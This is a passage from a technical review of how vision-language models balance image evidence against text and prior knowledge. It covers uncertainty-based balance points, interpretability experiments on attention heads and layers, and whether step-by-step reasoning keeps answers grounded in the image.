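where p(y) is the probability of each possible answer token y. Entropy is near zero when one token has nearly all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads. With H_t for the entropy from the text alone and H_v for the entropy from the image alone, the relative uncertainty is

ΔH_rel = 2 · (H_t − H_v) / (H_t + H_v)

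This measure of relative uncertainty ranges from −2, when all the uncertainty comes from the image, to +2, when it all comes from the text. For example, if the entropy is 0.2 for the text and 0.6 for the image, the value is −1. If a harder image raises the image entropy to 1.8, the value falls to −1.6.

For all six models, the probability of following the text fell steadily as the text became more uncertain relative to the image. When the image becomes harder to read, the text becomes less uncertain by comparison, so the models are more likely to follow it.

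The curves had similar shapes but different positions. Zhang and colleagues define a model's balance point as the value of ΔH_rel at which it follows the text half the time. The balance point was below zero for the Qwen models, so the text had to be clearly easier than the image before they followed it half the time. For the LLaVA models, it was near zero or above. Near the balance point, a model's leading answer also tends to switch back and forth across the network's layers.

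The balance point can reverse a conclusion based on simple counts. Qwen2-VL followed the image more often than Qwen2.5-VL did, but it was also more certain about many of these pictures. Its balance point was closer to zero, which means that Qwen2.5-VL had the stronger preference for images at equal uncertainty.

Zhang and colleagues call this an inherent preference, but that is doubtful because the balance points moved considerably when they repeated the test on other kinds of questions. The studies also disagree about Qwen2.5-VL. Barua and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter version gave text and images nearly equal weight and the 3-billion-parameter version favoured text.

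Another weakness of the formula is that it depends only on the ratio of the two entropies. Values of 0.02 and 0.06 give −1, just as 0.2 and 0.6 do, although a model with the lower values is almost certain of both answers. Zhang and colleagues found that the balance point moved towards zero when total uncertainty was high, so the ratio does not capture every effect of uncertainty. Their main analysis also includes only questions that a model answered correctly from each source alone, so it covers images that are hard to read but not missing images.

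### A marker on a ruler

These results show the direction of the shift but not whether it is the right size. To check that, researchers need a task where they can calculate the best possible answer. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) used a red marker on a line numbered from 0 to 1. They gave a model a picture of the line and a sentence about the marker's position, and the model estimated the position. The picture had six levels of blur and noise. The sentence had six levels of precision, from an exact number to a range half as long as the line. In the conflict trials, the positions given by the picture and the sentence differed by 0.05 or 0.10.

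The ideal weight on the image depends on how large the model's errors are when it uses each source alone. If its typical error is 0.05 from the image and 0.10 from the sentence, the formula from human perception gives the image a weight of 0.8. If blur raises the image error to 0.20, the weight should fall to 0.2. Xie and Alanwar compared the actual change in weight with the ideal change and expressed the result as a slope. In this example, a model with the ideal slope of 1 would lower the weight by 0.6, and a model with a slope of 0.5 would lower it by 0.3.

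| Model | Slope |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.43 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.35 |
| Idefics3-8B | 0.25 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 0.11 |

All six models adjusted in the right direction, but too little. The exact figures depend on how the calculation treats a phrase like "between 0.4 and 0.6". The table's figures assume that every position in the range is equally likely. Assuming instead that the middle is most likely, as in the formula for sight and touch, raises the top two slopes to 0.99.

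The averages also don't show how the models reached their answers. Between 39% and 78% of the answers were exactly the midpoint of the range in the sentence. An average weight of 0.3 on the image may therefore come from a model that usually copies the text and otherwise reads the ruler, whereas Ernst and Banks's rule predicts estimates that lie between the two sources. This pattern does not contradict the additive rule for answers such as "blue" or "gray", where a model has to choose one however it combines the evidence.

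Some models ignored or nearly ignored a poor image. When Xie and Alanwar removed the ruler, so that the image gave only a rough idea of the position, five models gave the image an average weight between 0.00 and 0.07. The ideal was between 0.02 and 0.20. Qwen3-VL-32B made the opposite error when given a clear image and a sentence stating the exact position. It put 70% of its weight on the image, although it could have copied the number from the sentence.

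Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, found a similar mixture in nine models, including several commercial ones. Their benchmark, BayesBench, asks for estimates of lengths, positions and distances from pictures, text or both. Many of the models gave a blurred picture less weight when estimating the ratio of two lines. GPT-5 Mini did not reduce the picture's weight enough when estimating the distance between the ends of a maze. Compared with the error of a constant guess, its error was about 1% as large when it used the text and 20% as large when it used the picture. An ideal combination would therefore have almost ignored the picture, but the picture still affected its answers. Adjusting too little can thus leave a model relying too much on either a bad image or text.

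Llama-4 Maverick did better with image and text together than the best weighted average of its estimates from each alone. Ma and colleagues suggest that it combines the two in a more complex way. Text might help the model read the image, for instance by indicating roughly where to look. The image would then contribute more alongside text than it does alone, and the separate estimates would understate what the model can do with both.

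### A purple banana

Like supplied text, a model's prior knowledge gains influence as the image gets worse. In another experiment, Xie and Alanwar recoloured objects in photographs to create, for example, a purple banana and a green stop sign. They asked each model either "What color is the banana inside the box?" or "What color is the object inside the box?" Neither question states a colour, but the word "banana" brings in the prior that bananas are yellow.

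On undamaged photographs, the models named the colour in the picture 64 to 79% of the time. Using the word "banana" instead of "object" lowered the probability of that answer by 4 to 9 percentage points. For things with no usual colour, such as cars and cups, naming the object did not lower that probability.

The researchers then reduced the colour in the photographs in steps. The effect of the name stayed about as small as before in absolute terms, but the models became less likely to name the right colour when the question said "object". Relative to that lower probability, the effect grew in five of the six models, from 6–12% with full colour to 10–36% at the fourth level. This fits the additive rule, since weaker image evidence leaves more of the answer to the prior. However, the experiment does not confirm the rule in detail, because Xie and Alanwar's predictions from each model's prior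 and its reading of the image failed a basic check on objects without a usual colour.

### Where the weights come from

The additive rule explains why the answer shifts when the image gets worse, but it doesn't explain the weights, which Barua and colleagues fit to the data and do not claim to predict. One hypothesis is that the weights reflect how useful each source was in training. Xie and Alanwar looked for signs of this in robot-control models, which receive camera images and a written instruction.

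In one set of simulated tasks, the scene was always the same, so only the instruction identified the task. When the researchers switched the instruction, the model OpenVLA-OFT carried out the new one in 97% of trials. In another set, each task had its own arrangement of objects, so the model could have learned to identify the task from the scene alone. It followed the switched instruction in only 0–1% of those trials. Another model, π0.5, did so in 28%, so training methods matter as well.

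However, a model does not always learn to use a cue just because it is useful in training. When Xie and Alanwar trained OpenVLA further on images with a coloured square that identified the task, it did not learn to use the square. It could already fit the training data by following instructions, so the square added little. Something similar may favour text in vision-language models, as Ahmed and colleagues suggested, but this experiment does not test that.

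### Is the shift a fault?

A model that has to choose an answer should rely more on the text as the image gets worse. Ernst (2006) counts this among the advantages of having more than one sense, because one estimate can substitute for another that is missing or degraded. In the example with the note, a model that gives "no" a probability of 0.27 with a clear scan should raise that probability when the scan is removed, because nothing left in its input supports "yes".

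The size of the shift can be wrong even when its direction is right, as the ruler experiments showed directly. This could also happen in medicine, because radiologists write their notes while looking at the scan, and the additive rule ignores this dependence. If a shadow on the film misleads both the radiologist and the model, adding their evidence counts one mistake twice. The note also adds little for a model that can read the scan well, but a lot for one that has no scan. Ideally, then, a model would give the note more weight when the scan is removed, but the models that Barua and colleagues tested kept that weight nearly constant.

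The size of the disagreement also matters. In Ernst and Banks's experiment, the heights that people saw and felt never differed by more than 11%, and the researchers expected that a larger gap might lead people to discount one of the senses. A note that reports no fluid and a scan that shows a lot of it are much further apart. The most likely explanation may be that they belong to different patients, in which case no weighting of the two makes sense and someone should check the file.

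The theory also does not account for refusals. Its log-odds compare two answers and always yield a probability, even when the input contains only the question. In that case s_J equals π_0, and the model answers from its prior.

Letting a model decline when its confidence is low would not solve this. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4, and declining scores 0. The model should then answer only if its most likely answer has a probability above 0.8. In the example with the note, "yes" has a probability of 0.73 when the scan is clear, so the model declines. When the scan is missing, "no" has a probability of 0.88, so the model answers. It is more confident without the image because it no longer has the evidence that contradicted the note.

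To respond properly, a model would need to track where its confidence comes from. A note at +5 and a scan at −3 add up to +2, the same total as a note at +2 with no scan, so both cases give "no" a probability of 0.88. A doctor would need to know that the note and scan conflict in the first case and that the scan failed to upload in the second, but the answer and its probability are the same in both.

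## Where in the network is the choice between image and text made?

Because the answer alone may not reveal which source decided it, researchers have also looked inside the network for traces of the image's contribution.

A language model passes each token's vector through a few dozen layers. In each layer, attention heads add information from other tokens to the vector, and a block called an MLP transforms the information already there and adds the result. The model predicts the first word of its answer from the vector of the last token in the prompt, so information from the image has to reach that vector to affect the word.

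### Reading, swapping, switching off and steering

The simplest method, the logit lens, applies the model's final step too early. If h is the last token's vector after some layer, then

provisional scores = W · norm(h)

where norm rescales the vector and W converts it into a score for every word in the vocabulary. Given a picture of a blue banana, a researcher can compare the scores for "blue" and "yellow" layer by layer. This shows which answer the model would give if it stopped there, but not whether that layer affects the final answer. Early layers may also hold information in a form that this readout misses. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the vectors, can find some of that information. However, it proves only that the information is present, and the model may never use it.

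Activation patching tests causes. The researcher runs the model twice, for example with "What color is this banana?" and "What color is a banana usually?", and copies the output of one component from the first run (the source) into the second (the target). If Δ is the score for "yellow" minus the score for "blue", then

restoration = (Δ_patched − Δ_target) / (Δ_source − Δ_target)

Suppose Δ is −2 in the source run, +4 in the target run and +1 after the patch. The restoration is 0.5, so the patched component can carry half of the difference between the runs. But a patch can reveal only what differs between the two runs, so if the questions differ, it may identify components that process the question.

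Ablating a component means replacing its output with zeros or an average. If the answer changes, it depended on that component, and if it doesn't, another component may have done the same job. Ablation can also push the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, so a good experiment compares the result with the result of ablating random components.

Steering adds a vector to the model's internal state, usually the average difference between two kinds of run. It can show that adding this vector is enough to change the answer, but the model may normally reach its answer in some other way.

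### Attention and credit

Attention weights look like a shortcut because they are easy to read off. A head's output at the last token is built from

Σ aⱼ · vⱼ

where aⱼ is the share of attention on token j and vⱼ is the information that the head takes from it. A head can put 60% of its attention on the image and contribute nothing about the banana's colour, if the vⱼ of those tokens hold something else. A head can also use the image without attending to image tokens, if earlier layers have moved the colour into the text tokens. And because the shares add up to 1, all the attention falls on text when someone omits the image, whether or not the text has become more important to the answer.

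Attribution methods measure effects on the output instead. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, used Shapley values, a technique from game theory. The Shapley value φⱼ of a token is the average change in the output's probability when that token joins different combinations of the others. The share of the credit that goes to text is

text share = Σ_text |φⱼ| / (Σ_text |φⱼ| + Σ_image |φⱼ|)

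In all four 7-billion-parameter models tested, text had a larger share than the image in every task. The image's share was higher when a model explained an answer than when it gave the answer.

A large text share does not show that a model follows the findings supplied in the text, because the text also includes the question, which any model needs in order to answer. The absolute values also hide the direction of each effect. For example, two image patches with values of +0.2 and −0.2 cancel out in the answer but add 0.4 to the image's total.

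### Early commitment and repeated switching

Zhang and colleagues applied the logit lens to their pictures of coloured shapes with conflicting text. When one source was much clearer than the other, the answer it supported scored higher from the early to middle layers onward. When the two sources were close to the model's balance point, the two answers had nearly equal scores for many layers, and the higher-scoring answer switched more often. LLaVA-1.6-7B averaged 1.43 switches in these balanced cases and 0.71 in the clear ones. Text about a different shape produced few switches (0.35 on average in LLaVA-1.5-7B), so the extra sentence alone does not cause the switching.

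One example paired a single picture with three texts. The model settled on the text's answer when the text was a plain statement and on the picture's answer when the text was hard to work out. With a text of medium difficulty, it hovered between the two answers.

Zhang and colleagues interpret the switching as hesitation, which they use to explain why a model's choices are mixed near the balance point. But the switching may just be a by-product of nearly equal evidence from the image and the text. When the evidence nearly cancels, the difference between the scores is close to zero, and a small contribution from any layer can change its sign. The additive rule that Barua and colleagues fitted to models' answers would produce the same pattern without a separate hesitation process.

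Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *Pixels Versus Priors*, tested whether the image and prior knowledge take effect in a particular order. They recoloured photographs of familiar objects, such as a strawberry turned blue, and asked three models either "What color is this strawberry?" or "What color are most strawberries?" When the question was about "this" object, the models named the colour in the picture 82–84% of the time. When it was about "most" objects of that kind, they gave the usual colour only 38–47% of the time, compared with at least 84% when the picture showed the usual colour.

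In LLaVA-NeXT, the object's usual colour often strengthened in the middle to late layers, and the picture's colour then overtook it near the end. The researchers conclude that models start from their priors and shift to the image later. Their counts support this mainly for LLaVA-NeXT, where the leading answer changed on 58% of the colour questions about "most" objects. It changed on 25% for Qwen2-VL and 11% for Janus-Pro, so in those models one answer usually led throughout. When the leading answer did change in Janus-Pro, it switched to the prior more often than to the picture's colour.

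Their steering vector was the average difference between the "this" and "most" runs on the same recoloured pictures, and they added it at the last token over several layers. This moved an average of 92.5% of colour answers and 74.6% of size answers from the prior to the picture. The reverse vector was weaker, moving 46–57% of colour answers and 28–52% of size answers from the picture to the prior. Since the vector comes from two differently worded questions, it may work by making the model act as if it had received the other question. If so, the experiment is little evidence of how a model weighs a picture against its prior when the question stays the same.

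### Seen but not reported

A model that labels a blue banana yellow may have failed to detect the blue or failed to use it. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) investigated this in ten models with 493 recoloured pictures from the same dataset. They measured the distance between a model's internal vectors for the blue banana and for an ordinary yellow one. If the model had failed to detect the blue, the vectors should have been closer together for wrong answers than for right ones. They were not consistently closer, and the average distance for right answers was between 0.81 and 1.20 times that for wrong ones.

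That distance reflects any difference between the two pictures, so the linear probes are better evidence. The probes could already identify the colour well a tenth of the way through each network (an AUC above 0.86, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Their confidence was almost the same whether or not the model went on to answer correctly. So, at least for bright colours on everyday objects, the errors seem to arise after the model has encoded the colour.

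Some of the paper's other evidence is weaker. Across seven models, the success rate had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the gap between the two answers' scores at the last layer, and only 0.20 with the distance between the vectors. The first figure is nearly circular, because the researchers count a success when the picture's colour has the higher score at that layer. The number of failures is also uncertain. InternVL2 gave the prior's colour the higher score on 42% of the pictures, but in a later test it got 83.6% of 293 of the same pictures right without any help. Some of the apparent failures may come from how the scores matched words to colours.

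Nooralahzadeh and colleagues then used patching at roughly the depth where the picture's answer first overtook the usual one. They copied the vectors for the entire prompt from the run with the yellow banana into the run with the blue one. In nine models, this changed 60–84% of outputs from the picture's colour to the usual colour. Copying only the vectors for the image tokens had 70–101% of that effect, while copying only those for the text tokens changed at most 2% of outputs.

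The answers depend on what the image tokens contain at that depth. The copied vectors come from a picture of a yellow banana, so "yellow" correctly describes the picture that the later layers receive. The experiment therefore does not show that the prior overrides the image.

Steering towards the picture to repair the failures raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.8 percentage points in three models, even at the best of five layers in each. In InternVL2, steering worked best at layer 3 and had almost no effect at the layer where the picture's answer becomes the leading one. Intervening at the layer where a decision becomes visible may therefore be too late to change it.

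### A few late heads

Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, used the same kind of pictures to study the opposite case, in which a model should set the picture aside. They kept only the items where a model said the strawberry was "blue" when asked its colour "here" and "red" when asked its "usual" colour. They patched every attention head between the two runs, in both directions, and found that 2.5–4.8% of heads had a marked effect, mostly in the second half of the network. Then they switched off the heads that had carried an answer from one run to the other.

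| Model | Heads switched off | Prior answers that became the picture's | Picture answers that became the prior's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9 | 84.9% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21 | 68.4% | 2.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 24 | 75.0% | 7.5% |
| PaliGemma-3B | 8 | 95.9% | 0.8% |
| PaliGemma-10B | 12 | 88.7% | 1.7% |

Without these heads, the models mostly named the colour in the picture, whichever question they received. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that the models follow the picture by default and that prior knowledge has to override this. The heads might do something simpler, such as carrying the word "usually" to the last token. Without that word, a model would answer as if the question were about the strawberry in the picture.

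The researchers acknowledge that the wording may partly explain their result. As a check, they selected heads by changing the picture and keeping the question fixed. Switching those heads off changed between 1.8% and 40.6% of the picture-based answers, so in some models a group of heads also matters a good deal for reporting the picture.

This study also shows that looking only for shifts in attention can miss heads that affect the choice. In the Qwen and LLaVA models, the selected heads moved about a fifth of their attention from the image to the text when the question asked for the usual colour. In PaliGemma, the selected heads attended heavily to the image under both questions, but switching them off had at least as large an effect as in the other models.

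Lietzow and colleagues changed only the last token, whereas Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found that patching the last token alone flipped at most 1% of answers. Depth probably explains much of the difference in results. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues intervened around the middle of the network, where the colour was still mostly in the image tokens and later heads could copy it to the last token again. The studies also differed in whether they varied the picture or the question.

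Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, found a similar concentration of influential heads in the final layers of LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Gemma3-12B. They showed the models strange scenes, such as a wolf howling at the sun, and had them complete "The wolf is howling at the". Adding the picture lowered LLaVA-NeXT's probability for "moon" from 78% to 17% and raised "sun" to 26%. Attention blocks tended to favour the picture's word and MLP blocks the usual word, which makes sense if the model stores its general knowledge in the MLPs and uses attention to bring in the picture's content from other tokens.

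### Captions and false counts

These conflicts set a picture against the model's own knowledge. In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) instead set a picture against a caption, which is closer to supplied reasoning. For example, they paired a photograph of a dog with the caption "A photo of a cat" and told four models which of the two to report. On one of their datasets, Pascal VOC, linear probes recovered both the picture's content and the caption's. In the last layers, probes also classified almost perfectly whether the two matched. The models therefore contained the information needed to warn a user about a mismatch, even though they often reported the wrong source.

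Hua and colleagues multiplied the outputs of single heads in Qwen2.5-VL by ten to find out which ones affect the choice. Amplifying one head in layer 11 shifted answers toward whichever source the question asked for. Accuracy at reporting pictures rose from 34.5% to 44.5% on CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs, and accuracy at reporting captions rose from 86.0% to 92.3% on Pascal VOC. Amplifying a head in layer 19 shifted answers toward the picture regardless of the question, which raised picture accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 47.5% but lowered caption accuracy on Pascal VOC to 55.0%. A third head, in layer 13, shifted answers toward the caption regardless of the question. Tenfold amplification is well outside normal operation, so these results show more about what the heads can do than about how much they usually contribute.

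In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment to pairing a clear scan with a false note. They first checked that a model could count the objects in a picture, then asked it to describe too many, for example four waterlilies when there were three. Models usually corrected the error when the picture had two to four objects. With more objects, their confidence in the count fell and they increasingly followed the false one, in some cases describing flowers that weren't there.

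The researchers ablated attention heads one at a time to see which ones made a model accept the false number, then ablated the most influential ones together.

| Model | Heads switched off | Followed false count, before | After | Gave true count, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 10 | 42.6% | 1.4% | 45.7% | 77.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 3 | 56.5% | 3.2% | 37.7% | 70.7% |
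| Janus-Pro-7B | 10 | 64.1% | 10.2% | 30.5% | 70.9% |

Switching off random heads in the same layers had little effect, and ordinary counting hardly changed. Switching off the targeted heads also made the models less likely to follow a false colour given in the prompt. The share of replies that did so fell from 99% to 5% for LLaVA-OneVision, but only from 85% to 45% for Janus-Pro.

This is good evidence that the models had the true count available and that the text displaced it. The most influential heads were in the first layers, far from the late heads that Lietzow and colleagues found. The choice between image and text may therefore not happen in a single place. A false number in the prompt can affect the calculation in the early layers, while a question about the usual colour of strawberries takes effect near the end. Rudman and colleagues found no consistent pattern in where the early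 heads directed their attention, so again only the intervention could identify them.

### What carries over to a missing image

None of the layer and head experiments described here traces a model given a blank or missing image, and none uses a medical model. Ortu and colleagues compare answers with and without the picture, but the late heads they describe are the ones active when a picture is present and creates a conflict.

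LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL share a language model, and five of the ten most influential heads for false counts are the same in both. These heads are probably ones the language model ordinarily uses to copy text. If so, they should keep working when there is no image, and text would gain influence simply because no visual evidence counters it, as the additive rule predicts.

An experiment could test this by giving a model the same false note with a clear image, a grey canvas and no image, and switching off the same heads each time. If the log-odds between the two answers moved by the same amount in all three conditions, the heads' contribution would be constant. If they moved more without the image, the network would be giving text more weight when it has no picture. The results for the canvas and the omitted image could differ, because only the canvas supplies input to the heads that read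 images.

The conclusion that models see well but use what they see badly is harder to extend to medicine. Rudman and colleagues and Lietzow and colleagues both excluded items where the model could not report the picture correctly. Fluid at the base of a lung is also much harder to see than a blue banana, and LLaVA-Med's accuracy on yes-or-no questions was not far above chance even with the scan.

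A linear probe for fluid would help separate the two kinds of failure. If it found fluid in scans that the model called clear, the model would have lost the finding after encoding it. If it found nothing, the encoder might have missed the fluid, or the probe might be too simple to detect it. A probe for the side of the body could also help explain why LLaVA-Med and MedGemma rarely followed edits that swapped left and right.

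## Does step-by-step reasoning tie an answer to the image?

Researchers supplied the false captions and counts in those experiments, but a model that reasons step by step writes its own text. That text could make its answer depend more on the image or less. For example, a model might receive a chest X-ray and write "The left lung base is hazy" before answering that there is fluid. If that sentence is true, it passes information from the X-ray to the answer. But the model may follow the sentence even when it is false and the X-ray, which is still in the input, contradicts it.

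One formula covers both possibilities. With v for the image, q for the question, r for the reasoning and a for the answer,

p(a | v, q) = Σ_r p(r | v, q) · p(a | r, v, q)

The sum runs over every reasoning text r the model might write. The image influences that text, and it may influence the answer again once the reasoning is complete. If the model doesn't use the image again when it answers, the last factor becomes p(a | r, q), and the image can affect the answer only through the text. The answer is still grounded in the image if the written observations change with it, but a false observation won't be corrected against the image.

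### Reasoning about medical images

In medicine, step-by-step reasoning often makes answers worse. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts*, had seven models answer medical questions either directly, in a word or phrase, or after reasoning step by step. Reasoning lowered accuracy in 34 of the 35 combinations of model and question set. The average loss was 1.4 points for Grok-4-fast, 5.1 for Gemini-3-Flash and 14.3 for Hulu-Med-7B, a medical model. Some of the loss may come from the format, because asking for a word or phrase probably makes open-ended answers easier to match with the reference answer.

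The researchers then blurred the images for two of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B. Accuracy fell steeply when the models used a chain of thought and more gradually when they answered directly. Replacing the image with a black one, or removing it, also reduced accuracy more with a chain of thought than with direct answers.

Wu and colleagues are right to call the stability of the direct answers "pseudo-robustness", because a model that relies on its prior can look resistant to bad images.

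They also conclude that a chain of thought depends more on the image than a direct answer does, but this is less certain. Without an image, a model that answers directly falls back on its prior, which is often right. A model that has to reason first may instead invent an observation, as in a mirage, and follow it to a wrong answer. It may also point out that the image is missing and get no credit.

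Suppose the image determines 40 of 100 answers under both direct answering and chain-of-thought reasoning, and all 40 are correct. Without the image, the model guesses 20 of them correctly when it answers directly, but gets only 10 right when it reasons from visual details it has made up. Accuracy falls by 20 points with direct answering and 30 with chain of thought, although both methods used the image equally. Swapping the images and counting the changed answers would better compare their use of the image.

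Another of their experiments gave the models help reading the image. On SLAKE, a set of radiology questions, a description from an expert-level model raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 66.2% to 81.2% when it used a chain of thought, and from 71.9% to 82.0% when it answered directly. When the prompt also gave the location of the relevant region, chain-of-thought answers became more accurate than direct answers in three of four models, but only by 0.1 to 0.2 points.

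Wrong descriptions and locations severely lowered chain-of-thought accuracy. The researchers take this to confirm that reasoning needs accurate visual grounding. But a description is text, so the result is equally good evidence that the reasoning follows whatever text it is given.

### Removing the image partway through

Removing the image before the model starts writing affects both its reasoning and its answer. To separate these effects, researchers have let a model start reasoning with access to the image and then removed it.

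In *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested QVQ-72B-Preview, a model that reasons at length, on mathematics questions with pictures, excluding those it could answer from the text alone. After the model had finished, they divided its reasoning into eight parts, kept the opening parts and had the model complete the rest without the image. Removing the image early lowered accuracy by about 20%. Removing it at the halfway point lowered accuracy only from 43.1% to 40.9%.

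Sun and colleagues call this "visual forgetting" and argue that the model relies too much on its own text in the later stages of reasoning. However, the model may no longer need the image by then. It may have already written down the details it needed, such as the lengths and angles in a diagram, and in some cases it may have already reached the answer.

A broader experiment comes from Sammani and Deligiannis (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*. They tested eight models with 2 to 38 billion parameters from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL-3.5 and Molmo2 families. As a model generates text, it stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a memory called the key-value cache, so that later tokens can draw on them. The researchers deleted the entries for all the visual tokens after the model had written 50, 100, 200 or 300 tokens, and let it continue. Averaging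 their results over the eight models gives these accuracies, in per cent:

| Question set | Image kept | Removed after 50 tokens | After 100 | After 200 | After 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogicVista (visual logic) | 45.6 | 33.4 | 39.2 | 44.0 | 44.9 |
| WeMath (mathematics) | 67.9 | 61.2 | 65.3 | 67.2 | 67.6 |
| MMStar (mixed) | 65.5 | 62.2 | 64.6 | 65.2 | 65.4 |
| HallusionBench (illusions and misleading images) | 71.5 | 70.7 | 71.4 | 71.5 | 71.5 |

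Removing the image after 50 tokens lowered scores by 12 points on logic problems and by less than 1 on HallusionBench. The researchers suggest that models need to use the image over several steps for mathematics and logic, while the other two sets depend more on an initial look.

They conclude that the image is largely unnecessary after 200 tokens. The table exaggerates how much accuracy recovers when the image is removed later, because removing it cannot affect an answer that is already complete. The prompts asked for brief reasoning, and Qwen3-VL-4B's responses on HallusionBench averaged 109 tokens. The LogicVista results are more informative because more responses were still in progress when the image was removed. Removing the image after 50 tokens cut Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy there from 51.6% to 27.9%, and removing it after 300 still cut accuracy by 4 points.

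This method also leaves some visual information behind, because the model computed its cached results for the question and the early reasoning while it had the image. Those results may contain details that the words don't mention. Sun and colleagues avoided this by resetting the cache, which forced the model to work from the written text alone.

### Has the model written down what it needs?

If written observations carry visual evidence, the moment when the model states the fact it needs should matter, rather than the moment when it reaches a particular token. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Qwen2.5-VL-32B with computer-generated scenes of coloured shapes. In one example, the conversation first established that the only yellow star was in the lower left. The model then had to count the green objects in that quarter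 of the picture, which required knowing colours that nobody had mentioned.

Blocking the model's access to the image before it had named any of the colours it needed lowered accuracy. Blocking access after it had named those colours, or had listed enough to determine the count, caused no measurable drop in accuracy.

They also replaced the stored image with one in which some objects had a different colour, which changed the correct count. This moved the model's answers towards the new count only if the model had not yet named the colours. Since those early answers followed the content of the replacement, blocking the image does not merely disrupt the model.

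Text from outside had a similar effect. A full description of the objects protected accuracy when the model lost the image, but one that left out their colours did not. *Seen, Said, or Forgotten?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for conversations. In its test of 80 images, a model stated one fact about each image but not another. The stated fact could still be recovered from the text after the image was removed. In 79 of the 80 cases, stating a fact also made the image less useful for later questions about that fact.

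These findings support the more favourable reading of visual forgetting, but they don't prove that the model relies only on the written words. By the time a model has named the colours, it may also have settled on an answer. Osaka and colleagues gave a model the same 64 tokens of reasoning under two conditions and then blocked the image. Accuracy fell by 6 points if the model had been able to use the image while processing the question, and by 14 points if it had not. Since the visible text was identical, the model must have kept information from the image that wasn't in the words.

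### When the written observation is false

The same habit is harmful when the observation is wrong. Zhang (2026, *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*) studied questions about position and depth, such as whether one shape is in front of another. The main experiments used seven open models with up to 8 billion parameters. After each model reasoned about a picture, Zhang removed the concluding sentence and gave the rest back with either the original picture or one for which the correct answer was the opposite.

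The image effect measures how far the answer follows the picture. With v for the original picture and v′ for the reversed one,

image effect = P(original's correct answer | v) − P(original's correct answer | v′)

It is 100 points if the answer always follows the picture and 0 if the picture makes no difference. The averages over the seven models were:

| How the pictures differ | Direct answer | Own reasoning held fixed |
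|---|---|---|
| Photograph mirrored left to right | 69.6 | 3.4 |
| Two objects pasted onto a photograph in the opposite order | 20.5 | 3.0 |
| Drawn shapes with the opposite one in front | 31.0 | 4.9 |

Once the models had written a description, the picture had almost no further influence. In the test with mirrored photographs, their reasoning ended in a false statement about left and right 125 times, and even with the original photograph, they corrected none of these statements.

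The experiment holds r fixed in the opening formula and changes v only in the last factor, so the right-hand column shows that these models rarely use the image again before they answer. The column does not measure grounding as a whole, because in ordinary use a model would write new reasoning for the mirrored photograph, which could change its answer.

Whether reasoning helps therefore depends mostly on whether a model describes the picture more accurately than it would have answered directly. Let W be the share of written relations that are true and D the accuracy of direct answers to the same questions. Then

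accuracy with reasoning − accuracy of direct answers = (W − D) + A

where A covers mismatches between the written relation and the answer. The equation holds by definition, but the size of A is an empirical matter. On natural photographs, A was usually close to zero, and W − D alone predicted the effect of reasoning with an average error of 1.3 points. Phi-3.5-Vision, for example, judged depth correctly 76% of the time when it answered directly, but only 54% of the relations it wrote were true. Reasoning lowered its accuracy by 23 points.

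On the sets of drawn shapes, Zhang examined 3,014 cases where a direct answer was right and the answer after reasoning was wrong. In 57% of them, the reasoning ended with a false relation. In another 24%, the relation was true but the model drew the wrong conclusion from it, often when the question reversed the wording. A model might write that F is in front of K and then answer "no" to "Is K behind F?"

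In three of the models, a linear probe recovered the true order of the shapes with 88–93% accuracy from activations at the word that stated the relation, even after adjusting for what the model had written. Some visual information was therefore present in the network but did not reach the text.

This might explain why reasoning hurts in medicine, since a subtle finding is probably harder to describe than to classify. Researchers could test this by scoring the findings a model writes about each scan and comparing W with D.

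The results also make forgetting a less likely cause of the errors in short reasoning. When Zhang replaced the reasoning with neutral text of the same length in a separate turn, accuracy stayed within 2.3 points of direct answering. Showing the image again after the reasoning recovered at most 0.8 points. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025), showing the image at regular intervals during reasoning gained somewhat more, about 1.5% over ordinary reasoning. The timing may explain the difference, because an image shown during the reasoning can still change what the model writes.

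Some of the newest commercial models do use the image when they answer. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon followed a swapped picture that contradicted their own correct reasoning. Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and HY4 followed their written reasoning, as the open models did. However, those three ran with their built-in reasoning switched off, while Claude and GPT reasoned again before answering. The extra reasoning may have helped Claude and GPT detect the conflict, so the models were not compared under equal conditions.

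### Training that rewards only the answer

Many models now learn to reason through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes its reasoning and an answer, and a program compares the answer with the known correct one. A simple version of the reward is

R = 1 if the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise

Training makes responses with higher rewards more likely. A correct answer earns the same reward whether it came from the image or from a pattern in the question, so this training could raise accuracy without making the model's answers depend more on the image.

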